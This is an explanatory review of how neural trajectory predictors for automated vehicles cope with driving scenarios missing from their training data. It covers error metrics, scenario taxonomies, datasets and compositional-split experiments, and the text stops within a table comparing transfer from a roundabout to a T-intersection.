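# How well trajectory predictors handle driving scenarios absent from their training data

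## Trajectory prediction and the meaning of an unseen functional scenario

Trajectory prediction forecasts where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from how they have just been moving. In an automated vehicle, it comes between perception, which detects and tracks nearby road users, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own path. The simplest trajectory predictors assume that a car keeps its present speed and heading. Most current ones are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They learn to predict the later part of each recording from the earlier part.

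No set of recordings contains every kind of traffic. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar road geometry, traffic density and driving norms among the conditions a self-driving car may meet outside its training data. For example, a predictor trained on many examples of car following and crossroads may encounter a roundabout for the first time. Experiments can test whether it still works there, but a roundabout can be new to a model in several ways, and experiments that look alike often test different kinds of novelty.

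### Inputs and outputs

Suppose a car approaches a crossroads at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while a cyclist waits at the kerb on the right. The predictor receives the recent track (position, speed and heading at short intervals) of the car, the cyclist and any other road user in range. It usually also receives a lane map, which represents each lane as a chain of points and records which lane leads into which.

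*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) writes such a scene as $s = (\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{C}, \mathbf{M})$, where $\mathbf{X}$ holds the tracks, $\mathbf{C}$ the map, and $\mathbf{M}$ extra information such as which road users to forecast. Every track is cut at the last observed moment, and the model estimates the part after the cut from the part before it, $\mathbf{C}$ and $\mathbf{M}$. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset from US cities, places the cut after 5 of 11 seconds. At ten positions per second, the model predicts 60 future positions of the car from 50 known ones. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, provides less history, about one second for eight seconds of future.

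Predictors return several trajectories, each weighted by how likely it is, because a car's track so far may not show whether it will go straight on or turn right. A model that could return only one path, and was trained to keep its average error small, would tend to predict a path between the two, over the corner of the pavement, where no car drives. Predictors usually return six trajectories, the number that *MotionLM* (2023) gives as the requirement of Waymo's forecasting challenge.

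### Measuring the error

Suppose the cyclist stays still and the car drives straight on at a steady speed. Let $x$ be the distance in metres along the road and $y$ the distance in metres to the left. The car's true positions after one, two and three seconds are (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). A predictor might have returned the following three forecasts.

| Forecast | Weight | Predicted positions | Distances from the truth | ADE | FDE |
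|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, slowing for the cyclist | 0.5 | (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0) | 1, 2, 3 m | 2.00 m | 3 m |
| Straight on, swinging out to the left | 0.2 | (10, 2), (20, 4), (30, 1) | 2, 4, 1 m | 2.33 m | 1 m |
| Right turn | 0.3 | (10, −1), (17, −4), (21, −12) | 1, 5, 15 m | 7.00 m | 15 m |

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all $T$ time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

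$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{x}_T - x_T\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the true position at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the predicted one. For the forecast that slows down, the ADE is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 metres.

When a predictor produces several forecasts, researchers usually score only the best. The minADE is the smallest ADE in the set, here 2 metres, and the minFDE is the smallest FDE, here 1 metre. The two values come from different forecasts, which is allowed. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, takes each minimum separately.

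The miss rate is the share of test cases in which even the best forecast ends too far from the true position. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues set the threshold at 2 metres, so the example counts as a hit. For Waymo, Ettinger and colleagues increase the threshold with speed and forecast time, and set it separately along and across the direction of travel. Miss rates on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

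None of these numbers depends on the weights, but Brier-FDE (also written Brier-minFDE) does. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a software framework that puts several datasets into one format, defines it as minFDE plus $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the weight on the best-matching forecast. The forecast in which the car swung out had a weight of 0.2, so the score is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so it adds little once minFDE reaches several metres.

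Best-of-six scoring is generous because a planner cannot know in advance which forecast will turn out best. In the example, the most heavily weighted forecast ended 3 metres off, a miss by the 2-metre rule. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, had a final error of 4.61 metres with one forecast and 1.36 metres with the best of six. Ettinger and colleagues also found that minADE keeps falling as a model makes more forecasts, regardless of how well it weights them. In unfamiliar scenes, a model that spreads its six forecasts widely may therefore show only a small rise in minFDE even though its most heavily weighted forecast is badly wrong.

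### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

The vocabulary for kinds of driving situations comes from safety testing. Driving a highly automated car far enough to prove it safe would cost too much, so engineers test it in chosen situations, which they need to describe to colleagues, in specifications and in simulators. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description for this purpose and described one example at each level.

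A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words, for example "a car follows a truck through a bend, both in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway". The words must come from an agreed vocabulary of things (car, truck, bend) and relations (follows, overtakes), so that different experts understand them the same way.

A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. "Bend" becomes a curve radius, and "motorway" becomes, among other things, a lane width. For example, the radius might range from 600 to 1,500 metres, the lane width from 3.5 to 3.75 metres, and the gap between the vehicles from 20 to 80 metres. Menzel and colleagues also allow probability distributions over the ranges and allow conditions that relate quantities to each other. For instance, "follows" requires the truck to be further along the lane than the car.

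A concrete scenario fixes every quantity to one value, such as a radius of 900 metres, a lane width of 3.6 metres and a gap of 45 metres. A simulator or a test driver can run a scenario only when it is specified at this level. One logical scenario with continuous ranges yields any number of concrete ones.

Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2023), in *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing*, applied the scheme to trajectory prediction. Their functional scenario "The AV (Ego) follows a curved road" becomes a logical scenario when it is given a speed range of 8 to 16 metres per second, and a concrete scenario when the speed is set at 9 metres per second. "Ego" is the ego vehicle, from whose point of view the scene is described.

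Whether two scenes belong to the same functional scenario depends on the level of detail in the description, which Menzel and colleagues leave to the use case. If "straight" and "bend" are separate terms, following a truck on a straight road and following it round a bend are two functional scenarios. If roads are described only by curve radius, a straight road is the limiting case of a very gentle bend, and the two scenes differ in one number. Recorded traffic consists of concrete scenes with no description attached, so researchers have to assign the functional scenario afterwards, from the place, the manoeuvre or the shape of the map. Winkelmann and colleagues also warn that a short list of parameters may describe real roads poorly, because their geometry can be arbitrarily complex. A scenario is therefore unseen only under a particular way of sorting scenes, and two papers may sort them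 differently.

### Four kinds of novelty

In the example of the car and the truck, the test bend might have a radius of 350 metres when no bend in the training data was tighter than 600 metres. Only a parameter value would be new. The same sentence would still describe the scene, so the functional scenario would be a known one. The forecast may still be wrong, because nothing in the training data constrained the network at that radius.

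A functional scenario can be new even when every part of its description is familiar. For example, the training data may show cars behind trucks on straight roads and lone cars in bends, but never a car behind a truck in a bend. Winkelmann and colleagues built a case like this in simulation, from car following on a straight road and lane keeping on a curved one.

For a predictor trained on motorways, a roundabout needs a new word to describe it. The training data contain neither its layout nor examples of how drivers give way on entry, circulate and exit. A manoeuvre such as a U-turn also needs a new word, even on an otherwise ordinary road.

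A new dataset may contain only familiar situations and still differ from the model's training data, because different sensors produced the tracks and a different team drew the maps. Feng and colleagues report that Argoverse 2 supplies 5 seconds of history, nuScenes (a smaller dataset) 2 seconds and Waymo 1 second. Of the three, only Waymo gives the size of each vehicle. Feng and colleagues can convert between the formats, but the datasets still differ in noise, in cities and in how each team selected its scenes.

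An unseen functional scenario is a new layout, a new manoeuvre, or a new combination of known elements. Changing only a parameter value does not create one, and a new dataset may or may not contain one.

Difficulty is separate from all four, because a scene can be hard to forecast even if the training data contain many like it. Feng and colleagues measure difficulty with a linear Kalman filter, a classical tracking method that here amounts to extending the present motion. The further its forecast ends up from the truth, the harder the scene. A sharp turn out of steady driving scores high whether the training data contain ten such turns or ten thousand. If a predictor does worse at roundabouts than on straight roads, that alone is not evidence that it fails to generalise, since it might do poorly at roundabouts even after training on them. The useful comparison is with a predictor that was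 trained on roundabouts and tested on the same scenes.

### The main datasets

Three commonly used public datasets come from sensor-equipped cars. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds, over 570 hours, from six US cities. Argoverse 2 holds 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds, also from six US cities. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes the third, nuScenes, as covering dense traffic in Boston and Singapore, and Wilson and colleagues put it at only 5.5 hours.

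The other four datasets were filmed from above. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) covers roundabouts, merges and intersections filmed by drones and traffic cameras, with drone footage from the US, China, Germany and Bulgaria. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) uses drone footage of 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes at six sites on German motorways. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) uses 10 hours of drone footage to track more than 11,500 road users at four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen. *The rounD Dataset* (Krajewski, Moers and colleagues, 2020) covers German roundabouts, also filmed by drone. Tactics2d's documentation page for the data, *rounD (LevelX)*, lists three roundabouts, six hours and 13,746 road users.

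Drone and car-based datasets suit different questions. A research group at one university in Aachen made highD, inD and rounD, all with drones, so moving from inD to rounD changes the road layout but keeps the recording method much the same. However, these datasets cover very few places. A model trained on three roundabouts can learn those three and little about roundabouts in general. The car-based datasets cover far more road (1,750 kilometres for Waymo, over 2,000 for Argoverse 2), but it is harder to say which scenarios they lack. Ettinger and colleagues searched the Waymo recordings specifically for merges, lane changes and unprotected turns, so merges are not an unseen scenario for a predictor trained on that data.

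### Why a random split tests none of this

Researchers usually test a machine-learning model on data held back at random. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 this way, with 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for the final test. If 2 percent of the 250,000 scenes showed a roundabout, about 4,000 of those would be in the training set and 500 in the test set, so every roundabout in the test set would have thousands of similar scenes in training. Combinations of elements in the test set would likewise have many similar examples in training. Speeds and curve radii in the test set will differ from the training values in the last decimal places, but they come from the same ranges and occur about as often. Both sets use the same sensors and map format.

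Averaging can also hide large errors in rare scenarios. If a predictor's error were 3 metres at roundabouts and 1 metre everywhere else, its average error on a test set with 2% roundabout cases would be 1.04 metres. A leaderboard that reported only this average would not show the larger error at roundabouts.

Competition organisers keep the test answers on their own servers, which stops entrants from tuning to them but does not make the test scenarios unfamiliar. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) point out in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* that the hidden scenes still share the training data's sensors, map format, geography and selection rules. They class such scores as in-distribution, meaning that training and test scenes come from the same mix. Not every benchmark splits its scenes purely at random. The original Argoverse kept its training and test sets geographically apart, according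 to *SSL-Lanes* (2022), so it tests predictors on new streets, though still in Miami and Pittsburgh.

Navarro and colleagues found that a random split is a weak test of how predictors handle unfamiliar scenes. They trained five predictors on about 45,000 Waymo scenes. With a random split, mean minFDE rose by 0.57 percent from the validation scenes to the test scenes. They then held out the 15 percent of scenes with the most bystanders, road users whom human annotators had judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle's behaviour, and deleted those bystanders from the test scenes. This time mean minFDE rose by 21.1 percent. The deletion accounts for at most part of that increase, because one of the five predictors receives neither the map nor the other road users, and its error still rose by 12.3 percent. Vehicles in crowded places evidently move in ways that are less familiar or simply harder to forecast,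 and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

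## New combinations of familiar driving situations

It is unclear whether the crowded Waymo scenes were unfamiliar or merely hard. Winkelmann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their simulated experiment on car following and bends. They tested two models on the same scenes, but had trained only one of them on scenes of that kind.

### Following a car round a bend

The simulations covered three scenarios. In car following, an automated vehicle drives behind another car on a straight road. In lane keeping, it drives alone round a curve. In the combined scenario, it follows another car round a curve. Each scenario supplied 2,000 training samples and 10,000 test cases. The model forecast the automated vehicle's own path, because the aim was to help engineers choose which scenarios to test.

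The predictor was VectorNet, a neural network that represents each lane and each vehicle's track as a chain of short vectors. It condenses each chain into a summary, then computes how strongly each summary should influence the others, so both the lane and the car ahead can affect the forecast. VectorNet can process any kind of road, including a bend with or without a car in it, but the quality of its forecast depends on what the training data contained.

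| Training data | Test scenario | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Combined scenario | Combined scenario | 0.52 m |
| Car following and lane keeping | Combined scenario | 4.69 m |
| Car following, lane keeping and 200 combined samples | Combined scenario | 0.83 m |
| 200 combined samples only | Combined scenario | 1.13 m |
| Combined scenario | Car following | 0.43 m |
| Combined scenario | Lane keeping | 14.86 m |

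The model trained on the two single scenarios had nine times the error of the model trained on the combination. Both were tested on the same cases, and all the data were simulated, so test difficulty, sensors and map formats cannot explain the difference.

A model trained only on single-scenario data had an error of 4.69 metres. Adding 200 combined samples, a tenth of the full set, cut this to 0.83 metres. Most of the improvement came from the 200 samples themselves, because a model trained on them alone had an error of 1.13 metres, about a quarter of the single-scenario model's. The single-scenario data reduced the error by a further 0.30 metres, but they helped only alongside examples of the two situations combined.

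In the other direction, a model trained only on the combination did well at car following on a straight road (0.43 metres) but very badly at lane keeping (14.86 metres). The lane-keeping error is roughly one to two seconds of travel at the speeds in the curved-road scenario. One plausible reason is that a straight road is much like a very gentle bend, but nothing in the training data resembled driving without a car in front. The network could take its speed from the car ahead in every training sample, so it had no example of what to do without one.

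### What the training data leave undetermined

A made-up example, with numbers that do not come from the experiment, shows how a model can fit both single scenarios perfectly and still fail on the combination. Consider two rules for forecasting a vehicle:

- Rule A: it steers along the lane.
- Rule B: it steers along the lane unless a car is ahead, in which case it holds its present heading.

Let the vehicle travel at 12 metres per second and let the bend have a radius of 200 metres. In three seconds the vehicle covers 36 metres of the arc, and by then the lane has moved sideways by 200 × (1 − cos(36/200)), or about 3.2 metres. The two rules give these sideways displacements:

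| Situation | In the training data? | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, car ahead | Yes | 0 m | 0 m |
| Bend, no car ahead | Yes | 3.2 m | 3.2 m |
| Bend, car ahead | No | 3.2 m | 0 m |

Training adjusts a network to reduce its error on the training samples, and both rules have zero error on those samples. More samples of the same two scenarios would not distinguish the rules, and neither would a test set drawn at random from those scenarios. Their predictions differ only when there is a car ahead in a bend, by 3.2 metres after three seconds and by about 9 metres after five.

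*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper shows that such predictors can behave very differently once deployed.

Chance alone does not determine which of the fitting rules a network learns. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately built image datasets with this defect. Colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together in the training pictures, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures in which each property pointed to a different class. The networks relied overwhelmingly on colour. For two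 of the three network types, accuracy on the other properties was one in three, the same as guessing, and the preference hardly changed over ten random starting points.

Their explanation is that networks tended to settle on the simplest property, meaning the one that the smallest network could represent. A network with about 1,200 parameters could memorise the colour labels, while shape needed 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000.

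Rule B may be easier for a network to learn than Rule A, even though Rule A is shorter in English. To apply Rule A, a network has to read the lane map, whereas holding the present heading requires only the vehicle's own track. In the training data, the road was always straight when there was a car ahead, so a network could treat the presence of a car as a sign that holding the heading is enough.

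VectorNet may have learned something like Rule B, but this is uncertain. An error of 4.69 metres is consistent with that rule, but also with a network whose output on unfamiliar input follows no describable rule. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a forecast, could help distinguish these explanations. It is clearer that examples of the two single scenarios did not determine what should happen in the third, while 200 examples of the third nearly did.

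### When separate factors are enough

Under certain assumptions, a model can infer an unseen combination from its parts. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied this for classifiers in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. Their running example is photographs with two attributes, bird type and background type, where training covers three of the four pairings. They assume that each attribute contributes a separate term to a sum that describes the image. Given this, they prove which unseen pairings a classifier can handle, and that it cannot in general handle any others.

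The same bookkeeping applies to the driving example. Write each scene as four digits that stand for straight road, bend, no car and car, with a 1 where the description holds. Car following is then (1, 0, 0, 1), lane keeping is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the combination is (0, 1, 0, 1). An unseen scene is within reach if it is a weighted sum of the training scenes, with weights that may be negative but must add up to 1. With only the two single scenarios, every such sum has the form

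$$w\,(1,0,0,1) + (1-w)\,(0,1,1,0) = (w,\; 1-w,\; 1-w,\; w)$$

To match the combination, the first digit requires $w = 0$ and the last requires $w = 1$, so no weight works. A fourth scene, a lone car on a straight road, changes this:

$$(0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) - (1,0,1,0) = (0,1,0,1)$$

The combined effect equals the effect of the bend plus the effect of the car, minus the baseline that both include. Winkelmann and colleagues simulated only three scenarios, which did not include the baseline.

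If such sums held in general, far fewer training situations would be needed. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) uses the same arrangement, a baseline plus each factor alone, for models that generate data. It proves that, under its assumptions, the number of combinations a model can generate grows exponentially with the number of training situations. With ten yes-or-no factors, 11 training situations could cover 1,024 combinations.

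However, the baseline scene alone would not distinguish Rule A from Rule B, because a lone car on a straight road goes straight under both. The assumption that the effects add up excludes Rule B. The bend shifts the vehicle by 3.2 metres and the car ahead does not shift it, so the two together must shift it by 3.2 metres. Rule B makes an exception for the combination, which a sum of separate effects cannot do. An ordinary neural network does not have to add the effects, so it could train on all three scenes and still learn Rule B.

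Imposing the restriction would not always be right, because real driving contains exceptions. If the car ahead has broken down in a bend, the driver behind steers around it, which could not be predicted from how drivers take bends or how they follow moving traffic on a straight road. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied a related task, in which networks steer a simulated car from camera images. They changed the kind of road, season, weather, time of day and other road users, one to three at a time, and found that the effects were not additive. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing the season and switching from day to night together was especially harmful. They measured driving success rather than forecast error, and each change introduced a condition missing from the training data, so the result is better evidence about whether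 effects add than about how predictors handle new combinations of familiar conditions.

### Sorting recorded traffic into pairs

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) automatically sorts recorded traffic into combinations such as "bend, car ahead" and holds some of them out of training. It uses about 500,000 trajectories from the Waymo data. Each road user the model must forecast, including pedestrians and cyclists, is called the "ego" and gets two labels, an "ego" label for its own situation and a "social" label for its relations with others.

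The ego label starts from 346 numbers that describe the road user's position, velocity, acceleration and path curvature, the type of lane, compliance with the speed limit, and the distance to stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed bumps. The social label starts from 1,443 numbers. These include how crowded the scene is and the motion of the closest other road user in each of several relative positions (ahead in the same lane, behind, head-on, crossing from the left and so on). They also include how fast the two road users are approaching each other and how far apart in time they would reach the point where their projected paths come closest.

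All of these numbers come from the recorded second before the forecast begins. If the labels also used data from after that point, they would reveal part of the trajectory to be predicted.

Grouping scenes directly by 1,443 numbers, many of them redundant, would work poorly, so Stoler and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress them. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer, here 16 numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the input from that layer. To reconstruct it well, the network has to keep the most important information in the middle layer. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for the ego and social descriptions and for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

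K-means clustering then places a chosen number of centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. With 11 clusters on each axis, a vehicle can fall into any of 121 ego–social pairs. One pair might contain vehicles that are slowing for a stop sign while another car crosses from the left, though the clusters come without descriptions.

### Kalman difficulty

Stoler and colleagues chose which pairs to hold out using Kalman difficulty, Feng and colleagues' measure of how hard a scene is. A Kalman filter estimates a vehicle's position and velocity. At each new observation, it predicts where the vehicle should be, compares this with the measurement and corrects its estimate. Once the observations stop, the filter can only predict, and the linear version extends the last estimated motion without accounting for lanes, traffic lights or other cars.

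Take a car that has been travelling at 10 metres per second and now brakes steadily to a stop over four seconds.

| Time | True distance covered | Kalman forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 15 m | 20 m | 5 m |
| 4 s | 20 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| 6 s | 20 m | 60 m | 40 m |

Feng and colleagues use the error at the end of the forecast, which is 40 metres here. They class scores below 30 as easy, from 30 to 50 as medium and from 50 to 100 as hard, so this stop counts as medium. Stoler and colleagues rank clusters by the average of the errors at two, four and six seconds, which is 21.7 metres here. But the car may just be stopping at a red light, one of the most common events in city traffic, and a trained network may forecast such a stop well.

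In Feng and colleagues' results, a higher score did not always mean a larger error. They trained MTR (Motion Transformer), a network that won Waymo's 2022 forecasting challenge, on nuScenes. Its Brier-FDE on nuScenes test scenes was 2.73 for easy scenes, 4.52 for medium ones and 4.25 for hard ones. When they trained it on three datasets together, which contained far more medium scenes, the error on medium scenes fell by a third to 2.97, while the error on hard scenes hardly changed.

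Easy scenes dominate the public datasets. About 24 percent of Waymo trajectories and 46 percent of Argoverse 2 trajectories have a Kalman difficulty below 10. Stoler and colleagues compute the error within each difficulty class and average over the classes, so that easy cases don't outweigh harder ones. This also makes their errors look large compared with ordinary Waymo scores.

### Closed-world and open-world splits

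For the open-world split, Stoler and colleagues remove from training every road user in the ego cluster with the highest average difficulty, whatever its social cluster. They do the same with the most difficult social cluster, and repeat until the test set is large enough. Removing one cluster of each kind would eliminate 21 of the 121 pairs (a full row and a full column of the grid, which share one cell). As a result of this procedure, every test case has at least one label that never occurs in training.

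The closed-world split starts the same way, but then puts half of the pairs in each removed row or column back into the training data. Both labels of every test case therefore appear in training, but only in other pairs. This split corresponds to Winkelmann's experiment. The open-world split is closer to testing on a new element.

In both splits, the test scenes are on average about 20 percent more difficult than the familiar scenes used for comparison, so averaging over difficulty classes matters. Stoler and colleagues trained a small, roughly 2.5-million-parameter version of MTR and compared its errors on familiar and unfamiliar pairs. In the closed world, minADE was 0.2 percent higher on unfamiliar pairs, minFDE 7.8 percent higher and Brier-FDE 6.9 percent higher, an average increase of 5.0 percent. In the open world, the increases were 7.8, 19.0 and 17.4 percent, an average of 14.7 percent.

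These averages don't show how the loss built up over time. In the closed world, the best forecasts were about as accurate as before over the whole eight seconds and lost accuracy mainly near the end. This rise in error is small, but it is larger than in the random split by Navarro and colleagues, where the minFDE of a larger MTR rose by 0.2 percent.

Difficulty cannot easily explain the gap between 5.0 and 14.7 percent, because both test sets were harder than their familiar counterparts by a similar margin. The additive reasoning about bends and cars offers an explanation. For a held-out closed-world pair of ego cluster e and social cluster s, training usually includes e with another social cluster s′, s with another ego cluster e′, and the pair (e′, s′). If the effects of the clusters roughly add up, these three pairs determine the fourth. In the open world, at least one of e and s is missing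 from training altogether, so the held-out pair cannot be inferred this way.

### A gating network and a difficulty head

Stoler and colleagues then made two additions to MTR, totaling fewer than 100,000 parameters. Both come after the network condenses a scene into an internal representation and before it turns that representation into trajectories.

One addition comes from image labelling. *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning* (2019) built a network from small interchangeable modules in order to recognise new pairings of an object and an attribute. A second network, the gating network, takes the object and the attribute as input and computes how to connect the modules. The input to module $j$ in layer $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below:

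$$u_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_i g_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, o_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad g_{ij}^{(\ell)} > 0, \quad \sum_i g_{ij}^{(\ell)} = 1$$

Here $o_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is the output of module $i$ in the layer below, and $g_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ is the weight that the gating network gives it. This design is meant to let modules learn reusable parts of the task, although nothing guarantees that they will. If one module learned to handle slowing behind another car and a second learned the effect of a bend, the gating network could give weight to both modules the first time the two situations occur together.

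Stoler and colleagues use three layers of 12 modules. Their gating network receives the autoencoders' 16 ego numbers and 16 social numbers instead of the cluster labels, which would be useless for a cluster absent from training. With these numbers, even an unfamiliar scene has a position relative to familiar ones. They retrained the autoencoders for this on the training portion alone, to keep information about the test scenes out of the model.

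The other addition is a difficulty-prediction head, a single linear layer that estimates the Kalman error at two, four and six seconds from the same internal representation. The true errors can be calculated during training because the recordings include the road user's later motion. To estimate these errors well, the representation must include signs that the road user is about to change its motion, such as a red light or a car cutting across. The part of the network that produces trajectories can use those signs too.

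| Split | Model | minFDE, familiar pairs | minFDE, unfamiliar pairs | Average gap, against unmodified MTR | Average gap, against the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | MTR | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Closed world | MTR with both additions | 4.41 m | 4.84 m | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Open world | MTR | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Open world | MTR with both additions | 4.28 m | 5.01 m | 11.5% | 12.8% |

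Stoler and colleagues report that the additions reduced the gap from 5.0 to 2.8 percent in the closed world and from 14.7 to 11.5 percent in the open world. But the 2.8 and 11.5 percent figures compare the improved model's error on unfamiliar pairs with the unmodified model's error on familiar ones, and the improved model also did better on familiar pairs. Measured against its own error on familiar pairs, the improved model's gap is about 7.2 percent in the closed world, wider than before, and about 12.8 percent in the open world.

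The improved model is still the better choice of the two, because its errors are lower on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. But the closed-world result is weak evidence that the gating network recombines familiar elements as intended, since the additions helped more on pairs the model had trained on.

Tests of each addition alone also show that most of the closed-world gain came from the difficulty head, which has nothing to do with recombination. On unfamiliar pairs, the difficulty head alone reduced minFDE by 14 centimetres and the gating network alone by 5, compared with 15 for the two together. In the open world, the difficulty head alone slightly increased the error, and only the two together clearly reduced it, by 14 centimetres. Differences of a few centimetres may be noise, because there is only one figure per model and no spread over repeated training runs.

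### Why the loss is so much smaller on recorded traffic

The error in Winkelmann's experiment rose by about 800 percent, against 5.0 percent in the closed world. Part of this difference comes from how the two studies made their comparisons. Winkelmann and colleagues tested two models on the same scenes, and one of the models had trained on scenes of that kind. Stoler and colleagues tested one model on two different sets of scenes and trained no second model on the held-out pairs, so it is unknown how well such a model would do. If it reached a minFDE of 4.0 metres on those pairs, the increase in error due to unfamiliarity would be 25 percent rather than 7.8 percent. If it also ended at 4.99 metres, there would be no increase. The scoring is also lenient, because it counts only the best of six forecasts.

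Even so, a better comparison would be unlikely to turn 5 percent into 800. The difference in the amount of data, half a million trajectories against 2,000 samples per scenario, probably doesn't explain the rest. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on two properties, such as colour and shape. Each property had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. Winkelmann's design is the same, but with two values per property. Quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy on unseen pairings 60 to 80 percent short. Accuracy improved steadily when they increased the variety of pairings, and it exceeded 90 percent on most of their datasets when training included more than three quarters of all pairings.

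The closed-world split has that kind of variety, since even a cluster that Stoler and colleagues partly removed still occurs in training alongside about half of the clusters it is usually paired with. In Winkelmann's data, by contrast, a car ahead occurred with only one kind of road, and a bend with only one state of traffic. A large recording of ordinary traffic contains many pairings almost by accident, which may be the main benefit of its size.

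A model trained on varied data can still fail on new combinations. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports on a robot arm that picks up objects on instruction. During training, each object appeared in three regions of the workspace. In the test, it appeared in two other regions, where the model had seen only different objects. The success rate fell from 44 percent to zero. The arm no longer reliably reached for the object named in the instruction, which suggests that the model had associated each object with its usual places.

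The clusters also blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. K-means divides a continuous range of scenes, so two vehicles on either side of a border may be in nearly the same situation. The clusters in *LongComp* have silhouette scores between 0.31 and 0.50, on a measure that approaches 1 when clusters lie far apart and 0 when they touch, so they are real but far from isolated. A held-out pair can therefore have close neighbours in the training data that differ from it in little more than their cluster labels.

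Stoler and colleagues also assign individual road users, not whole scenes, to training or test, because two road users in one scene can be in very different situations. As a result, the model may have trained on the same moment at the same junction from another vehicle's viewpoint, with the same lanes and lights and much of the same traffic, even though the test vehicle's pairing of labels is new.

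Finally, the held-out pairs do not correspond to functional scenarios. The clusters summarise one second of motion and surroundings, so vehicles at a roundabout could be spread over many of them, alongside vehicles slowing or turning elsewhere. If *LongComp* holds out one such pair, the other roundabout scenes stay in the training data. The 5.0 percent therefore applies to rare pairings within otherwise familiar traffic, not to a road layout entirely missing from the training data.

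## Transfer between intersections, roundabouts, merges and altered roads

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups ran a more drastic test than *LongComp* by training a predictor on one type of road and testing it on another. These models are old, and each was trained at only a handful of sites, so their error figures are mainly of historical interest. But most of the groups also trained a second copy on the target road type as a reference, which helps to separate errors caused by unfamiliarity from errors caused by the difficulty of the road type.

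### Describing a junction by its gaps

Drivers entering a roundabout or turning out of a side road both look for a gap in the traffic they are joining, so their task is much the same even though the roads have different shapes. Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka (2020) built a predictor around this similarity in *Scenario-Transferable Semantic Graph Reasoning for Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Prediction*. The predictor's basic unit is the "dynamic insertion area", roughly a gap, which is a stretch of lane that a vehicle could move into. Other vehicles usually form its front and rear edges, and lane markings or kerbs form its sides.

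An algorithm follows the vehicle's path forward to the next point that constrains it, which may be a red light, a stop or give-way sign, or a place where a path with a car on it crosses or joins the vehicle's path. It measures all distances from that point. The algorithm then lists the gap ahead of the vehicle and the gaps on the conflicting paths. It records each gap's length and orientation, and the speed, acceleration, distance to the point and sideways offset from the lane's centre at each end of the gap. It treats a stop line at a red light as the front end of a gap, with zero speed.

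Suppose a car is 15 metres from such a point and moving at 6 metres per second. On the other road, one car is 8 metres from the point and the next is 30 metres from it, leaving a gap of 22 metres, and both are moving at 8 metres per second. The leading car reaches the point after 1 second and the following car after 3.75 seconds. Our car would arrive after 2.5 seconds, so it could enter between them. These numbers are the same whether the other road is the ring of a roundabout or the main road at a T-intersection, and only the orientations would differ.

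The gaps then go into a graph neural network, which can process any number of items and the relations between them. This semantic graph network outputs four predictions for each gap rather than a trajectory: the probability that the vehicle will enter the gap, where the gap will then be, where in the gap the vehicle will be, and how long this will take.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on about 80 percent of 21,868 data points from one eight-way roundabout in the INTERACTION dataset. They trained the reference model on 80 percent of 13,653 data points from a T-intersection without traffic lights, then tested both models on the remaining 20 percent of the T-intersection data.

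| Result at the T-intersection | Trained at the roundabout | Trained at the T-intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Error in time of entry | 2.12 s | 1.49 s |
| Error in the gap's location | 4.24 m | 2.67 m |
| Error in the vehicle's place in the gap | 4.87 m | 1.41 m |

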